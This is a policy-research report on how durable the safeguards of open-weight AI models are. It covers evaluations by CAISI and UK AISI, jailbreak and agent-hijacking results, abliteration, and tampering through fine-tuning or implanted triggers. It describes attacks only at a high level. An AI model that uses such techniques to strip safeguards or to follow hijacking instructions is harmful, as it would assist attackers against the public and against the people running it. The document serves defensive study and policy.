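An institute can measure a downloaded model's capability, for example by setting it hacking tasks. It can measure the unaltered model's compliance by sending harmful requests and counting how many the model answers. To measure the durability of the safeguards, it has to attack them by fine-tuning the model or editing its weights, and then send the requests again.

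A model can do very well on compliance even if its safeguards are not durable. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes tests in which Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, sent more than 130 models hundreds of requests that someone planning an attack might make. Open-weight models scored about the same as closed ones, but every abliterated model failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 as released, and an abliterated version scored about 3. The score measures how consistently a model refuses, with more weight on the most serious subjects, but not whether anyone could act on the answers.

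Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, had similar results in biology. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra says her team tested a few open-weight models and found that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She considers tamper-resistant safeguards the ideal but is unsure anyone will achieve them. She also stresses that information is a small part of a biological attack, since the attacker would still have to obtain materials, then build, test and release the agent.

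### What the American guidelines ask of developers

The US AI Safety Institute released a first draft of its voluntary guidelines on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, in July 2024 and a longer second draft in January 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the institute received comments from more than 70 experts and revised the text partly to make it more useful to developers of open models. The AI Alliance, an industry group that favours open models, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

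The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) applies to general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of weights and are very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to public safety, or that someone could easily modify to become so. Adding safeguards doesn't exempt a model. The *Deep Ignorance* models, with 6.9 billion weights, are too small to qualify, as are the protein models and the version of Evo 2 that researchers retrained cheaply. The institute acknowledges that people can misuse smaller, specialised models but leaves them out of the guidelines.

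An appendix lists four ways to make a model safer during training:

- filtering out training data that could give it dangerous abilities, such as biological sequences
- training it to refuse harmful requests
- training it so that later fine-tuning is less able to remove its safeguards
- using unlearning to reduce its harmful knowledge

The institute warned that these methods vary widely in effectiveness and told developers to rely on one only where they have evidence that it works. It didn't rank the methods or say how much retraining a safeguard should withstand. The draft came out seven months before *Deep Ignorance*, when there was little evidence that filtering worked.

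The institute's advice on testing is more demanding. When measuring a model's dangerous abilities, developers should get the best performance they can from it, including by fine-tuning it. They should also have a red team, a group that plays the attacker, try to get past the safeguards. The team should have at least as much information as a real attacker would, and the developer should make up for any shortage of time or resources. Developers should consider every level of access an attacker might have, up to the weights themselves, and find the lowest level at which the red team succeeds. If anyone can download the weights, attackers can do more than write prompts, so following this advice means letting the red team retrain the model. The institute doesn't set a minimum for the training steps, data or money such a test should use.

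The institute suggests offering a model through a company's servers and learning from how people use it before publishing the weights. It also recommends a margin of safety, because attackers will keep learning how to misuse the model and get around its safeguards. If a developer can't manage the remaining risk, it should consider changing or delaying the release. Developers who do publish weights should give people a way to report misuse and work with hosting sites to deal with versions intended for misuse. They should also publish their criteria for filtering training data where possible, which would make it easier to compare filters that are now poorly documented.

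In the guidelines, the institute counts only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. This could weaken the case for durable safeguards. Where comparable models without refusals are already available, a new model adds little marginal risk even if its safeguards fail at once, so its developer has little reason to improve them. Under the same principle, a developer whose model is well ahead of other open models is expected to do more, and durable safeguards would do the most good in that case.

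### What CAISI tested

CAISI and NIST have published five evaluations of Chinese models that were open-weight or about to be. UK AISI took part in the last one.

| Models | Published | Main comparison models | Capability | Compliance as shipped | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Tested | Tested | No test reported |
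| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, earlier DeepSeek models | Tested | Political censorship only | No test reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Tested | No test reported | No test reported |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Tested | Tested | Not tested |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, leading US models | Cyber only | Observed during cyber tests | No test reported |

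NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost all of the 19 benchmarks used. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

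The 94% figure matters most for people who can't alter the model, such as customers of a company that hosts it. NIST's announcement gives one combined figure for the American models, of which only gpt-oss is open-weight, so readers can't tell how much of the gap is due to the difference between open and closed models and how much to DeepSeek's safety training.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. Hijacking differs from misuse because the victim is the person running the model. That person has no reason to remove safeguards against hijacking, so they don't need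 to survive deliberate tampering.

Two months later CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. It scored 50.5% on one hacking benchmark, CVE-Bench, where V3.1 scored 36.7% and GPT-5 65.6%. On another, Cybench, it tied with V3.1 at 40.0%, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. CAISI also found that the model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. This is evidence of how Moonshot's training shaped the model's political answers, but it doesn't show whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

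### How CAISI measures the gap between models

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI combined nine benchmarks into one score. It used a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each exam question from the same set of results. Here the models are the students:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(model's ability − task's difficulty))

CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 more points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so by this measure GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds:

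10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) ≈ 14

On this basis CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggested a gap of two months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that weren't public, so its estimate is less likely to be skewed by a favourable choice of benchmarks or by the model having been trained on the answers. CAISI's estimate is at the top of the range of four to eight months that UK AISI had earlier given for open models in general.

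The gap had narrowed by the time Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and that its cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI used different tests, made up of narrow cyber tasks, and also estimated that GLM-5.2 was four months behind. CAISI still found GLM-5.2 well behind the strongest closed models. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

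### How readily GLM-5.2 helped

The GLM-5.2 assessment is the most detailed of the five on compliance. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It sent them to the model directly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both with and without the jailbreak, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

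When CAISI gave the model the work without the malicious explanation, however, it never refused to develop an attack on ten ExploitBench tasks, each allowing up to 300 messages. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent help with offensive hacking unless the request is openly malicious. An attacker could exploit this weakness in the refusals without changing the model's weights.

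GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters on, as the public gets them, and GLM-5.2 without a filter, as someone who downloads it would get it. The comparison therefore reflects what users of each model can do, but it doesn't show how much less Z.ai had trained its model to refuse.

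GLM-5.2 did better on hijacking. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against it. When a program kept trying new attacks, it held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American models.

In these tests, CAISI left each model's built-in refusals in place and did not test versions with the refusals removed. It acknowledged these limits and described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models.

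### A compliance test can miss what filtering does

CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct. This makes it a suitable test of refusal training but not of data filtering. A filtered model with no refusal training might answer every question in confident but incorrect detail, and so score badly even if the filtering had worked perfectly.

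An evaluation can also overrate a model's safety. A model that knows a lot of dangerous biology but refuses to discuss it would score well, even though someone with the weights could soon get it to answer. To evaluate an open-weight model's safeguards, testers need to check whether its answers are correct, and check again after trying to remove the safeguards.

A newer test, DualChem, does score correctness. Scale AI developed its 600 expert-written chemistry questions under a joint research agreement with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that the roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested got about half the questions right, and the best about 67%. The questions have both legitimate and harmful uses, and the models answered most of them even when they recognised this. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question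 had little benefit and high risk, but found no such pattern. The article doesn't mention retraining the models. An institute could still use a test like this on an open-weight model before and after tampering, because it would detect lost knowledge as well as refusals.

### Why the centre studies what it does

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it could have altered the weights without asking Z.ai. It measured other things, perhaps partly because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models and to assess how widely people use them and how they compare with American ones. The popularity of Chinese models is a practical reason for this interest. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August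 were Chinese and open-weight.

Testing models as their developers release them suits a government that wants to know whether American businesses should trust DeepSeek. A durability test might show little difference between American and Chinese models, since abliteration ruined the safety score of Llama 3.1, an American model, and could plausibly do as much damage to a Chinese one. That result would be more useful for safety research than for the government's purpose.

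The US centre's mandate does not rule out work on durability. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include developing guidelines to measure and improve the security of AI systems, and conducting unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. Work on durable safeguards would fit under either. Another listed duty is to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which might make the centre more inclined to offer developers a technique than to propose a requirement.

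The centre's agreements with companies are better suited to research on subjects other than durable safeguards. Closed developers supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards, which let the centre measure what a model can do without interference from those safeguards, but these developers have less need for a defence against retraining. The joint agreement with Scale could in principle cover any subject. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry, and that the company could build similar tests in any other field it wanted.

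Cost would matter if the centre repeated *Deep Ignorance*. Z.ai and DeepSeek don't offer matching models trained with and without hazardous text, so the centre would have to train its own. The computing contract for *Deep Ignorance* alone equalled nearly 5% of the centre's reported annual budget. Attacking an existing model's safeguards would cost far less, although fine-tuning a model the size of GLM-5.2 takes much more computing than fine-tuning the *Deep Ignorance* models.

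A commentary in Just Security proposes that the US government work with American developers on standards for trustworthy models. The standards would cover jailbreaks, hijacking, hidden backdoors and political alignment with an adversary, and any model that passed would count as safe. NIST already has the authority to issue such guidelines, but not to make them binding. The commentary argues that no Chinese model would come close to passing. That claim is harder to defend on hijacking now that GLM-5.2 has resisted every public attack CAISI tried. The larger problem is that the proposed standards don't cover tampering, so users could remove an open-weight model's refusals the same day it passed.

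### Joint work between institutes

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 unusually early. They published their assessment on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the date by which it planned to release the weights. Until the weights are released, a developer can still make changes to a model that reach every user. But testing this early limited the institutes to a small set of cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

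On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark in its own report, so differences of a few points mean little. K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models achieved it in an average of 20.

The institutes also gave K3 ten attempts at UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 completed the attack once and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. UK AISI and CAISI take this as evidence that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself once someone has given it access. The simulation was easier than a real network would be, because it had no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms.

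K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this. The institutes found this by testing the model as Moonshot offered it, without retraining it. If a model helps with offensive hacking as released, an attacker has no refusals to remove, and making its safeguards more durable would achieve nothing until the developer added some that worked.

Singapore's AI safety institute contributed to the paper on unlearning by Barez and colleagues. The institutes also exchange methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. NIST has announced the network's list of key practices and open questions on measurement. Shared methods would be particularly useful for durability, which researchers still have no common way to measure.

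## Where do research-priority statements place open-weight safeguards?

The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities, gives safeguards for open-weight models much higher priority in its second edition than in its first. The 2025 edition gave tampering one paragraph, while the 2026 edition makes open-weight safety one of three critical priorities. A ranking of AI security priorities from the same summer doesn't include the subject in any of its 18 areas.

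These statements record what a group agreed on or voted for. None of them measures how much harm a line of research would prevent, so how much weight they deserve depends on who took part and how the participants chose priorities.

### One paragraph in 2025

The first Consensus came from a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, attended by more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Staff of UK AISI and its Japanese, Korean and Singaporean counterparts contributed in a personal capacity, as did researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. An eight-member committee drafted the text from existing research agendas, including those of UK AISI and NIST, and participants commented over several rounds until it reflected points of broad agreement. The Consensus lists research directions without ranking them.

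Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) covered tampering in the robustness section of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, alongside prompt-based attacks and copying a model by training another on its outputs. They wrote that a few dozen steps of fine-tuning on harmful data could often undo the best defences. They suggested changing how developers pretrain models, and teaching models harmless but false information about dangerous topics. O'Brien and colleagues published tests of both ideas that August, and found that filtering pretraining data worked much better than teaching false information.

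In 2025, though, filtering pretraining data was not yet the preferred safeguard. Song and colleagues treated the evidence as mixed because harmful text in the data had made some models safer and others less safe.

### A critical priority in 2026

Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries and much the same drafting process. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) names three priorities as critical in light of the past year: preventing and withstanding the growing number of misuse incidents, the safety of open-weight models whose abilities approach those of the best closed ones, and AI systems that resist oversight. It doesn't rank the three.

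Bengio and colleagues' case for open-weight safeguards starts from their estimate that open models trail leading closed models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the skill. Developers of leading closed models have begun to classify them as high-risk for cyber and biological misuse and to add safeguards accordingly. If open models reach the same abilities within a year, they will lack safeguards of that kind. Bengio and colleagues warn that a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years", but give no probability.

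The document also sorts its priorities into seven policy areas, and open-weight safeguards appear in four of them. The cyber misuse section calls for researchers to retrain openly released models for harm and test what they can do. The section on biological and chemical security calls for unlearning that survives retraining. The child-safety section calls for ways to remove a model's ability to produce sexual images of real people and keep it from returning after fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

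The fourth area is open-weight safety itself. The authors describe training-data curation as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release", and *Deep Ignorance* supports this comparison with other safeguards. But the technical section on open weights cites that study's tenfold advantage and omits the experiments on DNA and protein models, where retraining undid filters with little compute. The authors do acknowledge there that nobody knows which abilities data curation works for, or how to do it well at scale. The section no longer includes the idea of teaching models false information.

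The 2025 edition describes defences that fail within dozens of steps, while the 2026 edition describes defences that withstand several hundred. This change does not show general progress, because the larger figure comes from Casper and colleagues' estimate for the most durable defence that outsiders had attacked, and the same paper says ordinary methods still fail within dozens of steps.

The 2026 paper also gives safeguards a more limited role than the topic's higher priority might suggest. It states that prevention alone can't be relied on once weights are public, and it devotes a main section to societal resilience, meaning preparation for attacks that do happen. Screening DNA orders and patching software faster would help whether or not anyone finds a durable safeguard.

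Employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group are among the contributors. Their involvement matters because the British and American governments have little power over Chinese developers. The paper argues that even rivals could share filters for bioweapon protocols and abuse imagery, since no developer gains from having such material in its training data. However, an employee's contribution doesn't commit the company to using a filter.

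### The international report

The *Singapore Consensus* describes itself as a complement to the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The report assesses evidence and makes no policy recommendations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give open-weight models one of the five sections in its chapter on risk management, alongside sections on general technical safeguards and resilience. The separate section shows that they consider the subject distinct enough to need one, but it doesn't rank open-weight research against other topics.

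More than 30 people wrote the report, and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations reviewed it. The report lists China and the United Kingdom among those countries, but not the United States. UK AISI and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat, but the writers have full control of the content.

Some governments want AI models to be open. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls responsible openness of AI models essential for India and the Global South. A government with that view has good reason to support safeguards that would make open models safer while keeping them open.

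### A ranking that leaves the subject out

Only one of the statements, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives numbered ranks. It describes an exercise led by RAND and the security firm Irregular. The team interviewed five experts and drew up about 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then met, added ideas, and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. The final list had 68 projects.

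The researchers converted the ratings to a steeper scale, on which a 3 counts as 1, a 4 as 10 and a 5 as 100. This makes the averages depend heavily on who gives the top mark. Suppose seven of ten experts rate a project 4 and the other three rate it 5:

average importance = (7 × 10 + 3 × 100) ÷ 10 = 37

That is enough to put the project in the top ten. If one of the three enthusiasts had given it a 4 instead, the average would be 28 and the project would miss the top ten.

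Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted existing efforts of a serious scale. They combined the results into a second score:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

An online hub for security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness, at 2.29, although its importance was only 8.75. Protecting running models inside secure hardware scored 42.73 for importance but 0.02 for cost-effectiveness. The formula assumes that each new project adds less when others are already under way. That assumption could be misleading for durable safeguards, since many teams have proposed defences and outsiders have broken most of them.

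The published agenda combines the top-ranked items on both measures into 18 areas, none of which concerns safeguards on open-weight models. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems ranks first for importance. The area with the closest wording, a "tamper-proof secure weight module", ranks eighth, but it is hardware to stop people from stealing or misusing a closed model's weights and does nothing for a model whose developer publishes them. It relates to open-weight safeguards only if a theft succeeds, because the thief can then retrain the stolen model like any open one, and only the safeguards built into its weights remain.

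Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of their recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's own services, such as security audits and red-teaming. Outside experts gave the scores, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The conflict warrants some caution about how highly those services rank, but it doesn't explain why open-weight safeguards are missing.

| Document | How the authors chose | Ranks its priorities? | Place of open-weight safeguards |
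|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus 2025 | Committee draft, then rounds of comments | No | One paragraph under robustness |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Review of evidence by a writing team, with outside reviewers | No | One of five sections on risk management |
| Singapore Consensus 2026 | Committee draft, then rounds of comments | Names three as critical, in no order | One of the three |
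| AI Security Priorities 2026 | Expert scores for importance and effort | Yes | None of the 18 areas |
| Open Technical Problems 2026 | Authors' review of gaps in research | No | The whole subject |

### Sixteen open problems

The most detailed agenda is *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by Casper and colleagues. They based its outline on four earlier reviews, including UK AISI's 2025 guidance. The paper covers only safeguards that use machine-learning methods, apply to open releases and are not trivial for users to disable, so it excludes content filters.

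| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms data curation works for; how to extend it to other languages, media and larger models; how training text gives rise to abilities |
| Tamper-resistant training | More durable unlearning; false beliefs without side effects; resistance to retrieving harmful information |
| Tampering tests | Rigorous test frameworks; which modifications to test; how to find effective attacks and defences; how to test thousands of models |
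| Staged release | Keeping withheld parts of a model secret; making split models practical; locking or encrypting models |
| Tracing models | Watermarks that survive changes; working out a model's ancestry; proving how a developer trained it |

The last two areas wouldn't make a safeguard harder to remove. Staged release gives a developer time to watch how people use a model before everyone can download it. For example, the developer could keep some layers on its own servers and let users run the rest. But users might reconstruct the missing layers, and constant traffic between the two parts slows the model down. Encrypting a model so that it runs only with the developer's help is further from being practical, since current tools handle only tens of millions of weights, less than a hundredth of the number in the *Deep Ignorance* models.

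Tracing methods could help people check developers' claims. For example, cryptographic proof of training could show that a company left a type of harmful text out of its data. Producing such a proof for the largest training runs takes far too much computing today.

### What remains to learn about training data

A filter has to be accurate in two ways:

precision = hazardous documents removed ÷ all documents removed

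recall = hazardous documents removed ÷ all hazardous documents in the dataset

A filter can remove useful knowledge if its precision is poor and leave dangerous knowledge in if its recall is poor. The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist had very high recall but much lower precision. Even a filter with 98% recall would miss 2,000 of 100,000 hazardous documents. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. If they do, a filter that works on a small research model could fail on a large one even if it misses no more documents.

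Filtering is also harder when the training data is multilingual. The *Deep Ignorance* models were trained only on English text, whereas commercial datasets draw on text from all over the web, and an English keyword list won't catch the same facts in Chinese or Russian. A developer also may not discover that the filter failed until the end of a long training run, and would then have to start again.

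The hardest question is whether a dangerous ability can emerge from text that a good filter correctly lets through. Casper and colleagues ask how much innocuous text this would take, of what quality, and how the answer changes with model size. They also ask whether filtering out text about one field damages a model's abilities in another. Small experiments can show how a particular behaviour emerges, but Casper and colleagues consider tests of realistic changes to frontier models' training data the most relevant to risk. Few people outside the companies that train such models could run these tests.

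### Unlearning and retrieval

Filtered models may help researchers design better unlearning methods. Present methods disrupt a model's activations, but there is little evidence that the disrupted activations resemble those of a model that never learned the subject. Casper and colleagues suggest studying models that never learned a subject, such as EleutherAI's, and designing training objectives around the findings. A model trained this way might be as hard to retrain as a filtered one, at a fraction of the cost, but nobody has shown that such training can reproduce a filtered model's internal state.

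Implanting false beliefs is difficult for a different reason, which is that facts depend on one another. A developer might train a model on the wrong temperature for a procedure while the model retains knowledge of the chemistry that implies the right one. Researchers can edit the weights that seem to store a fact or fine-tune the model on false documents. With either method, it is hard to make the new belief hold across different questions, and changing one belief can have unwanted effects on others.

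One kind of work needed on retrieval is measuring how much it helps filtered models. Human experts find better answers on the web than novices do, because they know what to search for and which results to trust. Casper and colleagues think the same may hold for models, but they knew of no direct test in large ones. Such a test would give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search tools and set them complex, realistic tasks, much harder than the open-book test in *Deep Ignorance*. If the filtered model did much worse, filtering would protect against more than recall of facts, but if it did about as well, search tools would cancel most of the benefit.

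The second task is to build a safeguard that stops a model from using dangerous documents and survives tampering. Circuit breaking can stop a model from using them, but it does not survive tampering. Casper and colleagues describe this problem as unaddressed, and it may be the most important of the 16 problems because AI systems increasingly work with search tools and long documents.

### Which attacks should a test include?

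Nearly all tests of tamper resistance rely on fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues want testers to cover the other ways of changing a model, including deleting weights and inserting hidden triggers for bad behaviour. They also warn that a user can bring out abilities well beyond those a developer advertises, known as "capability overhangs", by fine-tuning the model a little and giving it more time to reason. A developer that tests only the released version may therefore underestimate the risk, even if the model's safeguards are intact.

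Testers can't try every attack. Fine-tuning alone involves choices of data, step size, number of steps and training method, so five options for each would give 625 combinations. Researchers have to learn which combinations reveal weaknesses and which are redundant. Until then, a developer could pass a narrow test with a superficial safeguard, and a common test might even encourage this.

The number of models adds to the difficulty. Hugging Face already has trouble finding and removing models that break its rules, and retraining each one to test it would take enormous computing power. Casper and colleagues suggest combining tests with tracing which models descend from which. If a platform knew that 500 models descended from the same original, it could perhaps test a few and infer something about the rest. But tracing every model on a site like Hugging Face with current methods would take millions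 of comparisons.

### Why the statements differ

Timing explains part of the difference between the two editions of the Singapore Consensus. By the second edition, open models had become more capable, misuse incidents had increased, and *Deep Ignorance* had given researchers a result to build on. But timing can't explain why a ranking published in the same month as the second edition omits open-weight safeguards.

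The statements probably place open-weight safeguards differently because they define the field differently. Gekker and colleagues define AI security as the intersection of AI and cybersecurity, and they focus on protecting the most capable systems, their weights and the infrastructure around them. Under that definition, the owner of a published model has already given away the main asset to be protected. The Singapore Consensus starts from harm to the public, so a model that helps an attacker is equally relevant whether it was published or stolen.

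The method of choosing priorities also affects which topics are included. A committee that invites comments can add a topic without removing another, and the Singapore document includes dozens, whereas scoring makes topics compete for a few places. But the ranking doesn't show that security experts considered open-weight safeguards and judged them a low priority, because a topic can score well only if it fits the organisers' definition.

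The documents that prioritise open-weight safeguards also share several contributors. Stephen Casper led the attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, helped coordinate the writing of the first Consensus, was a lead writer of the second, belonged to the international report's writing group and is first author of the list of 16 problems. Sören Mindermann and Yoshua Bengio also worked on both editions of the Consensus, the international report and the list. All three know the field well, and more than 100 other people commented on each Consensus. Still, the agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

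### Has a place on a list brought funding or work?

There is little sign that the lists caused the research. The first Consensus appeared in June 2025, and *Deep Ignorance*, which tested two of its suggestions, followed in August. Building the filters, pretraining several models and attacking them takes longer than that, so the work must already have been under way. Casper was also involved in both, so the Consensus more likely recorded existing research than prompted it.

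UK AISI's priorities are easier to see in what its staff work on. Most authors on both *Deep Ignorance* and the later study of protein models were UK AISI researchers. The institute's 2025 guidance covers all five areas in the list of open problems. It was paying people to work on durable safeguards a year before the Singapore authors called the subject critical.

Funding is harder to trace to any of these documents. Bengio and colleagues hope theirs will inform research funding, but it is a scientific statement and does not oblige any government or company to spend money. They write that investment in AI's abilities still outpaces investment in safety. They also report that tests of open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning remain uncommon, although such tests are among the cheaper items on their agenda.

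One explanation, from Casper and colleagues, is that private developers have little incentive to create robust safeguards for open models because the benefits go largely to the public. The work is also risky for researchers and offers limited reward, because every defence will fail under enough tampering. Some developers obstruct good-faith safety testing with licence terms or technical barriers, and don't promise legal protection to the people who do it. Only the developers can change those terms, even if a funder pays for the research.

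## What do the institutes advise developers, and what has changed in practice?

UK AISI advises developers of open-weight models to filter their training data and to let auditors retrain a model before its weights go public. Few developers have reported doing either. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed hacking material from two stages of a model's training, and its rival Z.ai co-wrote a risk framework for open-weight models. The framework cites UK AISI's work repeatedly, but press accounts of Moonshot's decision don't credit any institute.

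### UK AISI's eleven measures

AISI published its guidance on 29 August 2025, after several developers had released unusually powerful open-weight models that summer. The guidance covers eleven measures of three kinds. Model-based measures build protection or identifying marks into the weights, scaffolding measures are add-ons that come with the model, and procedural measures concern how the developer tests, documents and releases it.

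| Measure | Kind | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training data curation | Model-based | Keep the model from learning hazardous material |
| Tamper-resistant fine-tuning | Model-based | Make a finished model harder to retrain for harm |
| Model provenance | Model-based | Trace altered copies back to the original model |
| Data provenance | Scaffolding | Mark AI-generated content so that researchers can follow its spread |
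| Monitoring and intervention tools | Scaffolding | Screen prompts, answers and the model's reasoning |
| Full-access audits | Procedural | Estimate the worst the model can do after tampering |
| Transparency and documentation | Procedural | Help outside researchers study the model and its effects |
| Staged deployment | Procedural | Find problems before the full release |
| Know your customer | Procedural | Give access only to users the developer has checked |
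| Pulling and replacing a model | Procedural | Slow the spread of a harmful model |
| Keeping high-risk models closed | Procedural | Avoid the risks of publishing the weights |

Researchers on AISI's Safeguards team rated the measures, and AISI describes the ratings as their best guesses at the time. AISI's two leading choices are training data curation, which reduces the risk of releasing a model, and a full-access audit, which measures that risk so the developer can decide whether to release the model.

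AISI's recommendation of data curation calls for some caution, because its own staff had helped test the technique in *Deep Ignorance*, released three weeks earlier. Since then, researchers have cheaply retrained protein and DNA models whose training data had been filtered, and Kyle O'Brien has said that filtering alone isn't enough. AISI did say future research could change its judgement.

Some procedural measures, such as staged deployment and customer checks, work only while the developer controls who has the weights. After publication, the developer can still stop further downloads, which AISI says can slow a model's spread, and can release a safer model to make the old one obsolete. A better replacement should attract ordinary users, but people who kept the old model because it was easier to misuse have no reason to switch.

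AISI's guidance, like the US AI Safety Institute's draft of January 2025, calls for fine-tuning tests and gradual release. It was written after *Deep Ignorance* and also singles out data filtering, which the US draft did not.

AISI also wrote an example checklist to accompany the guidance. Its questions are meant to help developers summarise how they managed the risks of an open-weight release, and AISI doesn't present it as a pass-or-fail test. The checklist could help with the poor documentation of filters that AISI noted at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. If every developer answered the same questions, outsiders could at least tell what each one had filtered.

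### What an auditor can do with the weights

In ordinary testing, an evaluator sends prompts to a model and examines its answers, which is close to what a customer of a closed model can do. AISI points out that this testing can't assess risks that come from modifying the model, so it isn't enough for an open-weight model.

An auditor with full access can start with the same prompts and then tamper with copies of the model. They might fine-tune one copy on hazardous text and another on harmless text, or search for changes to the activations that bring out forbidden answers. Repeating the original tests on each copy shows how much dangerous ability the tampering exposed. The creators of *The Safety Gap Toolkit* named their software after this difference:

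safety gap = dangerous ability after tampering − dangerous ability as released

The gap between a model's scores before and after tampering can mislead if an auditor reports it alone. In tests by Che and colleagues, tampering raised a circuit-broken Llama model's score on WMDP-Bio from 26% to 66%, a gap of 40 points. The original Llama model, which had no such defence, rose only one point, from 70% to 71%, but it was no safer, because users could access its knowledge from the start. An audit therefore needs to report the score after tampering as well as the rise.

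An audit after publication can warn defenders but comes too late to affect the release. Before publication, auditors can examine only the models that developers choose to share with them.

OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss resembled such an audit, but the company did it in-house. Wallace and colleagues argued that a key flaw in earlier safety tests of open-weight models was that they examined only the released version. They published their study on 5 August 2025, more than three weeks before AISI's guidance, so the guidance can't have prompted it.

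METR (2025) provided an outside review of how OpenAI ran its tests, but did not replace them with its own. METR recommended, among other things, that OpenAI give clear criteria for its danger thresholds. OpenAI's model card lists which recommendations the company applied and why. OpenAI also reviewed METR's account before publication and asked it to remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study, which the company considered confidential. METR removed the reference and says its conclusions did not change. An auditor who retrains the model has to take less on trust, though a developer could still attach conditions to what the auditor publishes.

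### One model family in 37

The broadest comparison of advice with practice is *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, which RAND published in May 2026. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly use evaluation methods designed for closed models, and that these methods don't account for the added risks of open weights. They propose a numbered set of alternatives, which they call proportional evaluation (PE). They also reviewed how developers had evaluated the open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one of the 37 model families met all of PE1 to PE4, and most met none of them.

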